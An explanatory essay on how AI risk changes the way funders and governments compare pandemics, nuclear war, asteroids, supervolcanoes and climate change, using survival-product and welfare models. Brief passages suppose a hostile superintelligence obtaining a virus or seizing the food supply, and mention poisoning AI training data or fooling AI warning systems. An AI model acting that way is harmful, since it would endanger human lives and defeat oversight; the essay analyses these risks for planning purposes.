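| Masks, ready now and usable for 5 years | 88% | 265% |
| Vaccine factory, ready in 5 years and usable for 20 | 49% | 148% |
| Air filters, ready in 20 years and usable for 30 | 19% | 57% |

Short timelines therefore favour protection that works soon, and AI can make such protection more valuable. For example, if a lack of knowledge now stops most attackers, restrictions on buying DNA prevent few attacks. They would prevent many more if AI supplied that knowledge.

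Critics also say that this debate leaves out the main reason to prioritise AI. Work on pandemics could keep all its value and still do less good than work on AI. The objection is fair, and calculating how much value one project keeps can't settle it, because we would also need to know what the same money could achieve elsewhere.

### Could biotechnology decide matters first?

The physician John Sotos draws the opposite conclusion about priorities. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) argues that an intelligence can't harm anyone without some means of acting on the world, such as weapons or biotechnology. People already control those means, and they can also use what he calls "savant" software, which outperforms humans in only one or a few fields. A superintelligence must by definition excel at biology too, so he reasons that software capable of designing a plague will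 exist before a superintelligence does.

Sotos supposes that N people could each end civilisation, and that each has a probability P of doing so in any year. The median time until someone does is

ln(0.5) / (N·ln(1 − P))

With 3,000 such people, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence no more dangerous than one of them shortens it by 28 days. With 180,000 people, roughly the number who published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, the median is 3.8 years.

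The combined hazard rate is about N × P, so we can compare it with a 5% yearly chance of transformative AI. The chance that biotechnology ends civilisation before transformative AI arrives is 5.7% if 3,000 people are able to end it, about 38% if 30,000 are, and 78% if 180,000 are. His conclusion therefore depends on very large numbers of people having this ability, and publishing papers on genetics is poor evidence that someone has it. Dickens doubts that anyone has it today.

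Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low, but it looks high compared with Righetti's model of bioterrorism. In that model, a capable biologist has a 0.06 in a million chance each year of starting an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Sotos's figure is about 17 times as high, and it is for a far worse outcome.

A superintelligence could be more dangerous than one more biologist. Sotos also considers one with a 5% yearly chance of ending civilisation, which would add as much risk as about 50,000 more people capable of doing so. In a world with only 3,000 such people, it would account for more than nine-tenths of the danger. But he argues that 50,000 capable people are more likely than software with the goal of killing everyone, and will come sooner.

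His practical advice is more convincing than his ranking of the dangers. Even a hostile superintelligence would need physical supplies, which take time to make, so securing laboratories and DNA suppliers could obstruct both it and human attackers. The software that worries him most is also a form of AI. If it lets more people make a plague, it raises h long before anyone builds a superintelligence, and an estimate of biological risk has to include it.

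## Can priorities be set one risk at a time?

Pandemics, nuclear war and AI usually get separate assessments, but a funder has to divide one budget among them. Prioritizing the projects that most reduce their own risk per dollar assumes that a percentage point of pandemic risk matters as much as a percentage point of AI risk, and that the value of each point stays the same whatever happens to the other risks. A large AI risk can make both assumptions wrong.

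### Survival as a product

Humanity gets through the century only if it survives every existential risk it faces. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the separate chances:

S = s_AI × s_bio × s_nuclear

Suppose the chance of survival is 60% for AI, 96% for pandemics and 98% for nuclear war, and that three programmes cost the same.

| Programme | Effect on its own survival chance | Gain in overall survival, ignoring AI | Gain in overall survival, including AI |
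|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | +1 point | 0.98 points | 0.59 points |
| Nuclear | +0.5 points | 0.48 points | 0.29 points |
| AI | +0.8 points | – | 0.75 points |

The 40% risk from AI reduces the value of the pandemic and nuclear programmes by the same factor, so the pandemic programme is still about twice as good as the nuclear one. A funder choosing only between those two can leave AI out of the comparison, however dangerous it is.

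That no longer works once AI safety is one of the options. The AI programme reduces AI risk by less than the pandemic programme reduces pandemic risk, yet it adds more to overall survival. If someone else then cut AI risk from 40% to 10%, the pandemic programme would be worth 0.88 points and again be the better choice, because progress on one existential risk makes progress on the others more valuable.

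Including AI can also change comparisons with near-term spending. If the pandemic programme's effect on survival would be worth 10 units without AI, and malaria nets are worth 7, the funder should choose the pandemic programme. With AI included, the programme is worth 6, but the nets are still worth about 7 because they save lives within a few years, so the funder should choose the nets.

All this assumes that the risks are independent. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 possible futures end in an AI catastrophe. A pandemic programme prevents extinction by a virus in 10 of the 1,000, and a nuclear programme prevents extinction by war in 7. If the risks are independent, AI later destroys 40% of the futures that each programme rescued, leaving 6 and 4.2. But rapid AI progress might cause both the engineered virus and the later AI catastrophe. If AI destroys 8 of the 10 futures rescued from the virus,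 the pandemic programme leaves only 2, and the nuclear programme is better because it still leaves 4.2.

*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises the habit of dividing the subject into nearly independent "cause areas", such as AI and engineered pandemics. The example supports that criticism for risks that AI strongly affects. The criticism matters much less for a choice between, say, two asteroid programmes.

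### Where should the next dollar go?

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* how to divide a budget among risks when the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each one. For each risk, let s be the chance of surviving it with no extra spending, a the amount by which spending the whole budget on it would raise that chance, and v the share of the budget it receives. The best division maximises the product of the terms (s + a·v) for all the risks.

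One way to derive the rule is to take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. A little more spending on a risk then raises the total at the rate

a / (s + a·v) = 1 / (s/a + v)

The next dollar should therefore go to the risk with the lowest value of s/a + v. Elga and colleagues call s/a the "complacency" appropriate to a risk. It is low when survival is unlikely or money is very effective. Spending starts with the risk that has the lowest s/a, and each dollar raises s/a + v for that risk. If this value reaches that of the next-lowest risk, the two risks share the remaining money.

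Suppose people have a 40% chance of surviving risk A and a 45% chance of surviving risk B. The full budget would add 40 percentage points if spent on A or 30 if spent on B, so the ratios of current survival chance to possible gain are 1 and 1.5.

| Allocation | Survive A | Survive B | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on A | 80% | 45% | 36% |
| Half on each | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Three-quarters on A, one-quarter on B | 70% | 52.5% | 36.75% |

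The last allocation is the best possible one.

The role of s is surprising. Elga and colleagues give an example in which people have a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the first chance to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%). The five-point gain helps more than the 40-point gain because it multiplies the chance of surviving both by 2.25 instead of 2.

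To test whether people see this, the researchers asked 2,072 Americans to act as the director of an organisation that fights existential risks. Each participant completed six tasks drawn from a set of 120, dividing an imaginary $100 million in each among projects against three independent disasters. In the first experiment, 783 participants learned how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce that likelihood. They spread the money too evenly. They gave more to risks that money could reduce easily, as they should, but didn't respond enough to low chances of survival.

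A second experiment presented the arithmetic in two other ways, in case that was the only problem, but neither improved the allocations. One group of 797 people saw the chances of avoiding each disaster. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance, which is the number they needed. The extra number seems to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed an attention check, compared with about a third in the other conditions.

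Elga and colleagues compare this with shopping. People are fairly good at choosing groceries by price per ounce, but comparing projects by risk reduction per dollar misleads them when the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each risk. Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers complete allocations, each labelled with its effect on the risk that at least one catastrophe happens, as in the table above. For a real budget, that figure would have to include AI risk even if none of the money went to AI.

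The participants were members of the public, and the researchers acknowledge that someone should repeat the experiments with policymakers. In the tasks, each dollar spent on a risk also helped as much as the one before, which is rarely true in practice.

### How much does it matter if every risk is small?

When Elga posted the study on a forum, a commenter pointed out that people in one sample task had less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three disasters. The commenter thought the real chance of avoiding near-term extinction was close to 100%. If so, the reductions in separate risks roughly add up, and the funder can buy the cheapest ones.

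Elga largely agreed. If people have a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small increase in the first chance does 10% more for overall survival than an equal increase in the second. If the first chance is 80%, the difference is about 24%. He added that Toby Ord had already noted, in Appendix D of *The Precipice*, that the effect is very small when all the risks are close to zero.

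Ord estimates the risk at about 10% for AI and 8% for the other human-made dangers combined. On those figures, reducing AI risk by one percentage point is worth 0.92/0.90, or 1.02, times as much as reducing the others' combined risk by one point. That difference is far too small to decide a budget. But for someone who puts AI risk at 75%, the ratio is 0.92/0.25, or 3.7.

Eliminating a risk can make a bigger difference than its size suggests. If two independent risks have probabilities of 80% and 10%, the chance of at least one occurring is 82%. Removing the smaller risk lowers that chance by 2 percentage points, while removing the larger one lowers it by 72. The larger risk is eight times as likely, but removing it reduces the total risk 36 times as much.

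For moderate risks, how easily money can reduce each one usually matters more. *A Critique of The Precipice*, written for an exercise in criticising influential texts, objects that Ord estimates the size of each risk but hardly discusses how easily it can be reduced. It says biological risk is probably easier to reduce than AI risk, because scientists understand it fairly well and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation. If a dollar removes twice as much biological risk as AI risk, AI's 2% advantage on Ord's figures makes little difference.

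When we don't know how risks differ in tractability, Ord recommends dividing the world's resources among them in proportion to their contribution to the total risk. According to the critique, he gives no proof, and the source he credits only conjectured the rule. The rule does hold for small risks if each doubling of spending on a risk removes a fixed share of its original size, and that share is the same for every risk. If returns never diminish, the rule fails, and when the risks are small it is usually best to spend the whole budget on whichever one money reduces most.

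### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Most pandemics and wars don't kill everyone, and the survivors still face whatever else goes wrong. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) studies how much consumption a society should give up to avoid such events.

In their simplest example, each of two catastrophes is certain to happen at a future date unless society pays to avert it. Each halves consumption at that date. Consumption today is 1, and welfare depends on consumption today (C₀) and later (C₁):

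V = −(1/C₀ + 1/C₁)

This formula assumes a relative risk aversion of 2, so an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone with twice the consumption. To avert a catastrophe, society gives up a fixed share of consumption both today and at the later date.

If only one catastrophe threatens, welfare is −(1 + 2), or −3, when society does nothing. Averting it at a cost of w gives −2/(1 − w). The two are equal when w is 1/3, so society should pay up to one-third of its consumption. If a second catastrophe also threatens, welfare without action is −(1 + 4), or −5, and averting just one gives −3/(1 − w). Society should then pay up to 40%, because the second catastrophe will make people poorer and so make the first one hurt more.

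Averting both is worth 60%, not 80%, because each further sacrifice is more painful when people have already given up a lot. Suppose each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption to avert:

| Policy | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Avert neither | −5.00 |
| Avert one | −4.62 |
| Avert both | −4.73 |

Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since it is worth 40% and costs 35%. But society does best by choosing only one, because once it has paid for the first, the second is worth only 33% of what remains, less than it costs.

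Their full model has catastrophes that strike at random, independently of one another, and can happen repeatedly. Each permanently removes a random share of consumption. The main results need relative risk aversion above 1, and Martin and Pindyck cite research in finance and macroeconomics that puts it between 2 and 5. To choose among several projects, they convert each willingness to pay w into a benefit B and each cost τ into a cost K, both measured in welfare:

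B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

where η is risk aversion. The best set of projects has the highest value of (1 + the sum of the Bs) divided by the product of the (1 + K)s. In other words, benefits add but costs multiply.

This means funding the best project first and then looking for the next best can fail. In one of their examples, project 1 has B = 1 and K = 0.5, while projects 2 and 3 each have B = 0.6 and K = 0.25.

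| Projects funded | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.33 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.41 |

Someone who starts with project 1 will add project 2 and stop, missing the best combination, which leaves project 1 out.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is still sound when projects are small compared with the economy and there aren't too many of them. A new laboratory or a city's flood barrier easily meets the size condition. In this model, the ordinary test also works for projects of any size if risk aversion is exactly 1. A project that costs more than it is worth by itself never becomes worthwhile when combined with others, as long as it affects only the catastrophe it targets.

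Martin and Pindyck also tried rough numbers for seven real dangers, including a very deadly virus, bioterrorism and climate change. With a risk aversion of 2, society should avert all of them except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe, where the benefits of averting them only just exceeded the costs. With a risk aversion of 4, bioterrorism drops out too, although the margin is much wider: averting it is worth 7.9% of consumption and costs 3%. The estimates for terrorism are largely guesswork, but they show that averting bioterrorism can look well worth the cost on its own and still not be worth it once society counts what it is spending on everything else.

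AI isn't among the seven catastrophes in Martin and Pindyck's example. If a project to avert an AI catastrophe were worth a substantial share of world consumption, funding it would raise the standard every other project has to meet. AI would also change the conditions under which people value protection. The table uses Martin and Pindyck's formula to show the most society should pay to avert a catastrophe that halves future consumption. The two AI cases are additions to their example.

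| What else happens | Share of consumption worth paying |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% |
| Another catastrophe halves consumption | 40% |
| AI doubles consumption | 25% |
| A 40% chance that AI leaves nobody alive by then | 27% |

Background danger therefore makes protection more valuable if it leaves people alive but poorer, and less valuable if it leaves nobody to protect. An analyst who wants to adjust a pandemic budget to account for AI has to say what kind of AI future they are assuming.

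The example also leaves out deaths. A later paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019), includes them and finds that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of annual consumption. Part of that value comes from the separate risk of economic collapse, so the risks still interact when the model counts lives as well as income.

### Thorstad on background risk

The value of preventing extinction depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that many estimates ignore this. He criticises, among others, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's calculation of what a $250 billion biosecurity programme could achieve. They assumed the programme would cut biological extinction risk by 1% of its existing level, and that ten billion people would live on Earth for another million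 years if no biological catastrophe ended humanity.

Other catastrophes could still cut humanity's future short. If the total risk of extinction is r per century and never changes, humanity's expected future is roughly 1/r centuries, so a 20% risk gives about five centuries instead of 10,000. Thorstad recalculated the cost of each year of life saved, which one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three ways of estimating biological risk had originally put at $18 to $50.

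| The programme lowers biological risk | Total risk 1% a century | Total risk 20% a century |
|---|---|---|
| In every century | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 |
| In this century only | $1,800–5,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

Thorstad thinks the second row is more realistic, because people today have little control over risks in distant centuries. He compares these figures with about $100 per year of life for the best global health charities. A government that pays tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life might still fund the programme at several of these prices, but a donor seeking the best use of money would probably choose global health.

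The answer also depends heavily on the size of the biological risk. That row uses a risk of about 0.005% to 0.014% per century. With the highest of the three sets of estimates, 0.5% to 2%, the cost at a total risk of 20% is only $250 to $1,000, even if the programme works for just one century.

If b is biological risk per century, v is the value of a century and the programme removes a fraction f of b in this century, Thorstad's result is

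gain = f × (b/r) × v

The programme's value therefore depends on biology's share of the total risk. Suppose biology contributes 3% a century, AI 10% and everything else 4%. Biology's share is 3/17, or 18%. An analyst who left AI out would calculate 3/7, or 43%, and overvalue the programme by a factor of 2.4. But if AI also doubled biological risk, biology's share would be 6/20, or 30%, and counting AI only as a separate danger would undervalue the programme.

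In *High Risk, Low Reward*, a summary of a related paper, Thorstad shows that this doesn't depend on singling out biology. If every century is equally valuable, cutting this century's total risk by a fraction f gains f·v, whether the risk is high or low. If centuries become steadily more valuable, the gain is f·v/r, which falls as the risk r rises. So campaigners who describe humanity's situation as desperate may weaken the case for protecting its distant future.

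The argument is strongest if risk stays high for many centuries, but the risk from AI may not last that long. If AI poses a single 10% risk, when people first build superintelligence, it reduces the value of preventing other extinctions by only about a tenth. A 10% risk that returned every century would reduce that value much more. Thorstad accepts that his argument fails if risk soon drops to a very low level and stays there. He calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis, using the phrase more broadly than Clancy does, and doubts that it is true. People who expect aligned AI to end the other dangers are in effect relying on this hypothesis.

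His calculation also covers only extinction. A biosecurity programme would prevent many smaller pandemics too, and people would receive those benefits within their own lifetimes, so a high risk of extinction in later centuries barely affects the value of those benefits.

### Measures that reduce several risks

Screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop a terrorist who works without AI, a novice following a chatbot's instructions, or an AI system trying to obtain a virus by itself. A funder with separate biosecurity and AI programmes may undervalue screening, because each programme counts only part of the benefit.

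Suppose screening costs $30 million a year. The biosecurity programme expects it to prevent $20 million in losses from attackers who don't use AI, and the AI programme expects it to prevent $18 million in losses that involve AI. Each programme rejects screening because its own benefit is below the cost, although the combined benefit is $38 million. Adding the two figures can also mislead. If both programmes had counted the same $10 million in losses from AI-assisted terrorists, the combined benefit would be $28 million, and they would be right to reject screening.

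Martin and Pindyck's model can handle a shared measure by treating everything it prevents as one catastrophe. In their rough numbers, nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism each strike about once in 25 years. A policy that prevented half of the nuclear attacks and a quarter of the biological ones would avert

0.5 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.03 attacks a year

If AI doubled the rate of bioterrorism, the same policy would avert 0.04 a year. An analyst could use that figure without deciding which department to credit.

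For very large measures, benefits can't simply be added, even when they don't overlap. In the two-catastrophe example, suppose one policy averts both catastrophes and costs 50% of consumption. A ministry responsible for only one of them would pay at most 40%, so both ministries would refuse. Adding their offers gives 80%, which is too high because averting both is worth 60%. Someone has to evaluate the two catastrophes together to see that the policy is worth buying at 50% but not at 70%.

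*A Critique of The Precipice* proposes a still broader kind of protection. The paper questions probability estimates for unprecedented events and recommends building up resilience, such as emergency supplies of food, water and medicine, before spending on particular risks. Resilience also works against dangers nobody has predicted. But the paper doesn't determine how much would be enough, and it is hard to see how a funder could do so without some estimate of which disasters are likely. Food stores could help people survive a pandemic or a nuclear winter, but would do little against a hostile superintelligence that controlled the food supply. The larger the share of total risk that comes from such a superintelligence, the less of the total this kind of protection covers.

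## For which other risks is it safer to leave AI out?

Biotechnology is one of the hardest subjects to study without considering AI, because AI may help both attackers and vaccine makers and may also make the virus deadlier. Some other global risks are much less affected by AI. The table compares four of them by whether AI changes the chance of the event, its harm and people's ability to respond. It also shows how far ahead an analyst can look before an estimate that omits AI becomes a poor guide.

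| Risk | Chance of the event | Severity | Ability to respond | How long an estimate without AI is useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | No change | Little change | Better detection and deflection | Centuries for frequency, years for the value of a project |
| Supervolcano | No change | Little change | Perhaps better warnings | Same as for asteroids |
| Nuclear war | Could rise or fall | Little change for a given exchange | Perhaps better warnings | A few years at most |
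| Climate change | Could rise or fall, through emissions | Depends on how rich and adaptable people are | Better clean technology | A decade or two |

### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

Asteroids are the clearest case for leaving AI out, because AI doesn't affect how often they hit Earth. In the RAND assessment, Willis and colleagues estimate that an asteroid about 30 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, hits roughly once a century. One about 300 metres across, which could devastate a country, hits about once in 100,000 years.

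Better detection can still change the estimate for the near future. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 120,000 chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre across will hit Earth in the next century. RAND's long-run rate for three-kilometre asteroids is higher, at 1 in 100,000 per century, even though asteroids that large are rarer. Ord's estimate is lower because astronomers have already worked out the paths of 95% of the asteroids above one kilometre, so few could hit without warning. AI might help find the rest, but any asteroid on course to hit Earth would still hit unless somebody deflected it.

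Even perfect detection and deflection could reduce the risk from these large asteroids by less than 0.001 percentage points over a century. That is far too small to affect a comparison with pandemics, for which forecasts run to several per cent. AI could conceivably add risk, since a spacecraft able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, but this is a remote concern.

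A similar limit applies to natural extinction risks as a group. Researchers cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh estimate from how long the genus *Homo* has survived that these risks total less than 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. If AI eliminated all of them, humanity's chance of surviving the century would rise by at most about 0.01 percentage points. One critic warns that early humans didn't depend on the fragile systems that support people today, so their survival may make the danger look smaller than it is.

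The value of an asteroid project is more sensitive to AI than the frequency of impacts is. Suppose a telescope would provide equal benefits every year for T years, but those benefits end if AI transforms the world, which has a constant yearly rate a. The share of the benefits that remains is

(1 − e^(−aT)) / (aT)

At a rate of 5% a year, a telescope that works for 10 years keeps 79% of its value, and a defence system meant to last a century keeps 20%. An analyst willing to accept a 10% loss can ignore AI for about four years at that rate, or nearly 11 years at Clancy's 2%. This test is severe because it assumes the telescope becomes worthless after the transformation.

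Supervolcanoes are similar, though supereruptions are more likely than large asteroid impacts. Willis and colleagues estimate that one occurs about every 15,000 years, or a 0.67% chance per century. That is about 800 times Ord's figure for large asteroids, but volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could kill everyone. Eruptions as large as Toba's, about 74,000 years ago, are rarer. Estimates of their frequency range from once in 60,000 years to once in six million.

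RAND found no credible way to prevent a supereruption, so AI has less to improve than with asteroids. AI might help scientists interpret warning signs, but Willis and colleagues describe present monitoring as inadequate, which limits the data it could analyse.

AI could also make either disaster worse by changing the society it strikes. If power grids and food deliveries come to depend on AI systems, an eruption that disables those systems could kill more people than the same eruption would today. An analyst can leave AI out when estimating how often supereruptions happen, but should be more careful about leaving it out when predicting how many people one would kill in 2080.

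AI could also affect asteroid risk indirectly, through war. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that a world recovering from nuclear war might be unable to divert an asteroid. If AI makes such a war more likely, it also makes an undefended impact more likely. But even if recovery took 20 years, the chance of a kilometre-wide asteroid hitting during that time would be only about 1 in 600,000.

### Nuclear war

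Whether AI matters to a study of nuclear war depends on what the study estimates. Scientists disagree about how much soot from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere and block sunlight. One team estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through the famine that follows, while another expects less soot and milder effects. AI has almost no bearing on which team is right about a given nuclear exchange.

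AI has much more to do with whether a nuclear war happens. Willis and colleagues report that published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. They also note that the risk can change quickly because it depends on human decisions. AI could affect those decisions in several ways.

The simplest possibility is that a badly designed system in the chain of command launches a weapon nobody meant to use. Willis and colleagues consider this the least likely. They think AI is much more likely to mislead people who still make the final decision. For example, *decision-support* software, which analyses information and advises commanders, could wrongly report an incoming attack.

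The evidence for this comes from outside nuclear forces. Studies of aviation, medicine and driving have found that people rely too heavily on automated systems and stop checking for themselves. Researchers have also made a self-driving car's vision system miss a stop sign by putting stickers on the sign, and have corrupted AI models by tampering with as little as 0.1% of their training data. An enemy might similarly fool a warning system. These experiments show such failures are possible, but not how often they would occur in a military system with several independent sensors.

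AI could also make warning systems more accurate, but that wouldn't necessarily make mistaken launches less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system produces 10 false alarms a year and leaders have a 1 in 100,000 chance of launching in response to each. The expected number of mistaken launches is 0.0001 a year. If AI cuts false alarms to two a year, but leaders trust the system so much more that they are ten times as likely to launch in response to each one, the expected number of mistaken launches doubles to 0.0002 a year.

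AI might also help one country find the weapons that another would use to retaliate. Suppose a country has 10 missile submarines at sea. If an enemy has a 50% chance of locating each one, independently of the others, it has about a 0.1% chance of finding them all. If better sensors and AI raise the chance for each submarine to 90%, the chance of finding all 10 rises to 35%. An aggressor doesn't need this ability to be dangerous. Willis and colleagues warn that an aggressor might start a war because it had too much faith in its technology.

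The country with the submarines might react to the same fear by preparing to launch sooner, which would leave less time to check a warning. Software can do serious damage before people intervene. In 2012, a fault in a new system cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in one day. But the case that something similar could happen with nuclear weapons rests on strategic reasoning, and nobody has measured how much AI has changed the risk.

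Even without that measurement, a funder choosing between bomb shelters and emergency food may not need to consider AI. If AI doubles the chance of war without changing the war's effects, both become twice as valuable.

### What did the United States and China agree?

In November 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

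China's public account is less specific. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Neither that article nor the fuller Chinese-language account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), mentions a military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

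Even if both governments keep to Bessent's version, it mainly addresses the route that RAND considers least likely. A president could order retaliation because of a false AI warning and still have kept a human in charge. A rule that requires leaders to confirm any warning with a source that doesn't use AI, or gives them a minimum time to decide, would do more to address the likelier routes. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders had also agreed in September to set up such a channel. The channel could also help if officials could use it to check a suspicious warning before responding.

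### Climate change

Climate scientists can leave AI out of some of the physics. A common approximation for the eventual warming caused by carbon dioxide is

warming = S × log₂(C/C₀)

where C is its concentration in the air, C₀ is the level before industrialisation, and S is the *climate sensitivity*, the warming caused by doubling the concentration. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the likely range of S as 2.5 to 4°C. AI may help scientists estimate S, but it doesn't change the true value.

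AI can change the carbon dioxide concentration, C. If it raised C at the end of the century from 560 to 620 parts per million, the eventual warming would increase by about 0.4°C, assuming a sensitivity, S, of 3°C. That is a serious amount, though smaller than the 1.5°C difference between the two ends of the range for S.

AI affects emissions most visibly through its electricity use. Willis and colleagues cite an estimate that training one model released about 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, as much as 55 average people produce in a year. They also mention warnings that AI might eventually use as much energy as a small country. The training figure comes from well before today's models, so it is a poor guide to current demand.

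AI's effects on economic growth and clean technology could matter much more. World emissions equal economic output multiplied by emissions per dollar of output. Suppose that without AI, output grows by 3% a year and emissions per dollar fall by 3% a year. The next table shows some invented effects of AI after 30 years:

| What AI changes | Yearly emissions compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Its electricity use adds 2% to emissions | 1.02 times |
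| Output grows by 5% a year instead of 3% | 1.78 times |
| Emissions per dollar fall by 5% a year instead of 3% | 0.54 times |
| All three | 0.97 times |

Electricity use hardly matters here beside the other two effects, which almost cancel, though they might not in practice. AI could make mining and farming more profitable long before it makes clean energy cheaper, and Willis and colleagues warn that software designed to maximise crop production might speed up deforestation if nobody programmed it to give weight to forests. They also think AI could reduce environmental damage by giving people better information. Overall, they judge AI about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as people already are, but this is their opinion, not a model result.

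A climate scenario can implicitly exclude transformative AI by assuming steady growth. If the world economy grows by 3% every year until 2100, that rules out the annual growth of more than 15% that Clancy used as a sign of transformative AI. A decade at 15% would make the economy three times as large as a decade at 3%, so emissions per dollar would have to be two-thirds lower to keep total emissions the same. It is therefore worth checking the growth assumptions of any long-run scenario before using it.

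Leaving AI out matters less over short periods. Willis and colleagues describe near-term temperature predictions as robust and those for later decades as more uncertain. A city deciding how high to build a sea wall for 2040 can probably ignore AI's effect on emissions. By 2100, AI could greatly change both the temperature and the city's ability to adapt.

### How do official assessments classify AI?

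Willis and colleagues list AI twice in their chart of global risks, once for how it worsens existing risks and once for the hazard of artificial general intelligence whose goals conflict with people's. But they found too little evidence that AI's effects on other risks would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years, the time frame the law set for their assessment. They made that judgement in 2024, and AI has become much more capable since.

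The British government's National Risk Register covers acute risks, meaning emergencies such as floods and attacks, while its *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) covers 26 medium- to long-term problems. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* has separate entries for AI use and capability, cyber threats, and climate change.

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the government kept all the risks under review (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

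The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) followed in July with seven new risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists new scenarios, including cyberattacks on water infrastructure and police systems. Defence Online (2026) links the update to AI, which it describes as making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. British government publications therefore also treat AI both as a risk in itself and as part of the background to other risks.

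Listing AI in both places doesn't show planners how much to adjust the other entries. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes a separate exercise by the Government Office for Science, whose scenarios run up to 2030 and range from slow AI progress to a take-off with severe risks. Planners could work out the adjustments by estimating each risk in the register under all five scenarios. The estimates for volcanic eruptions should barely change, while those for cyberattacks might change a great deal.
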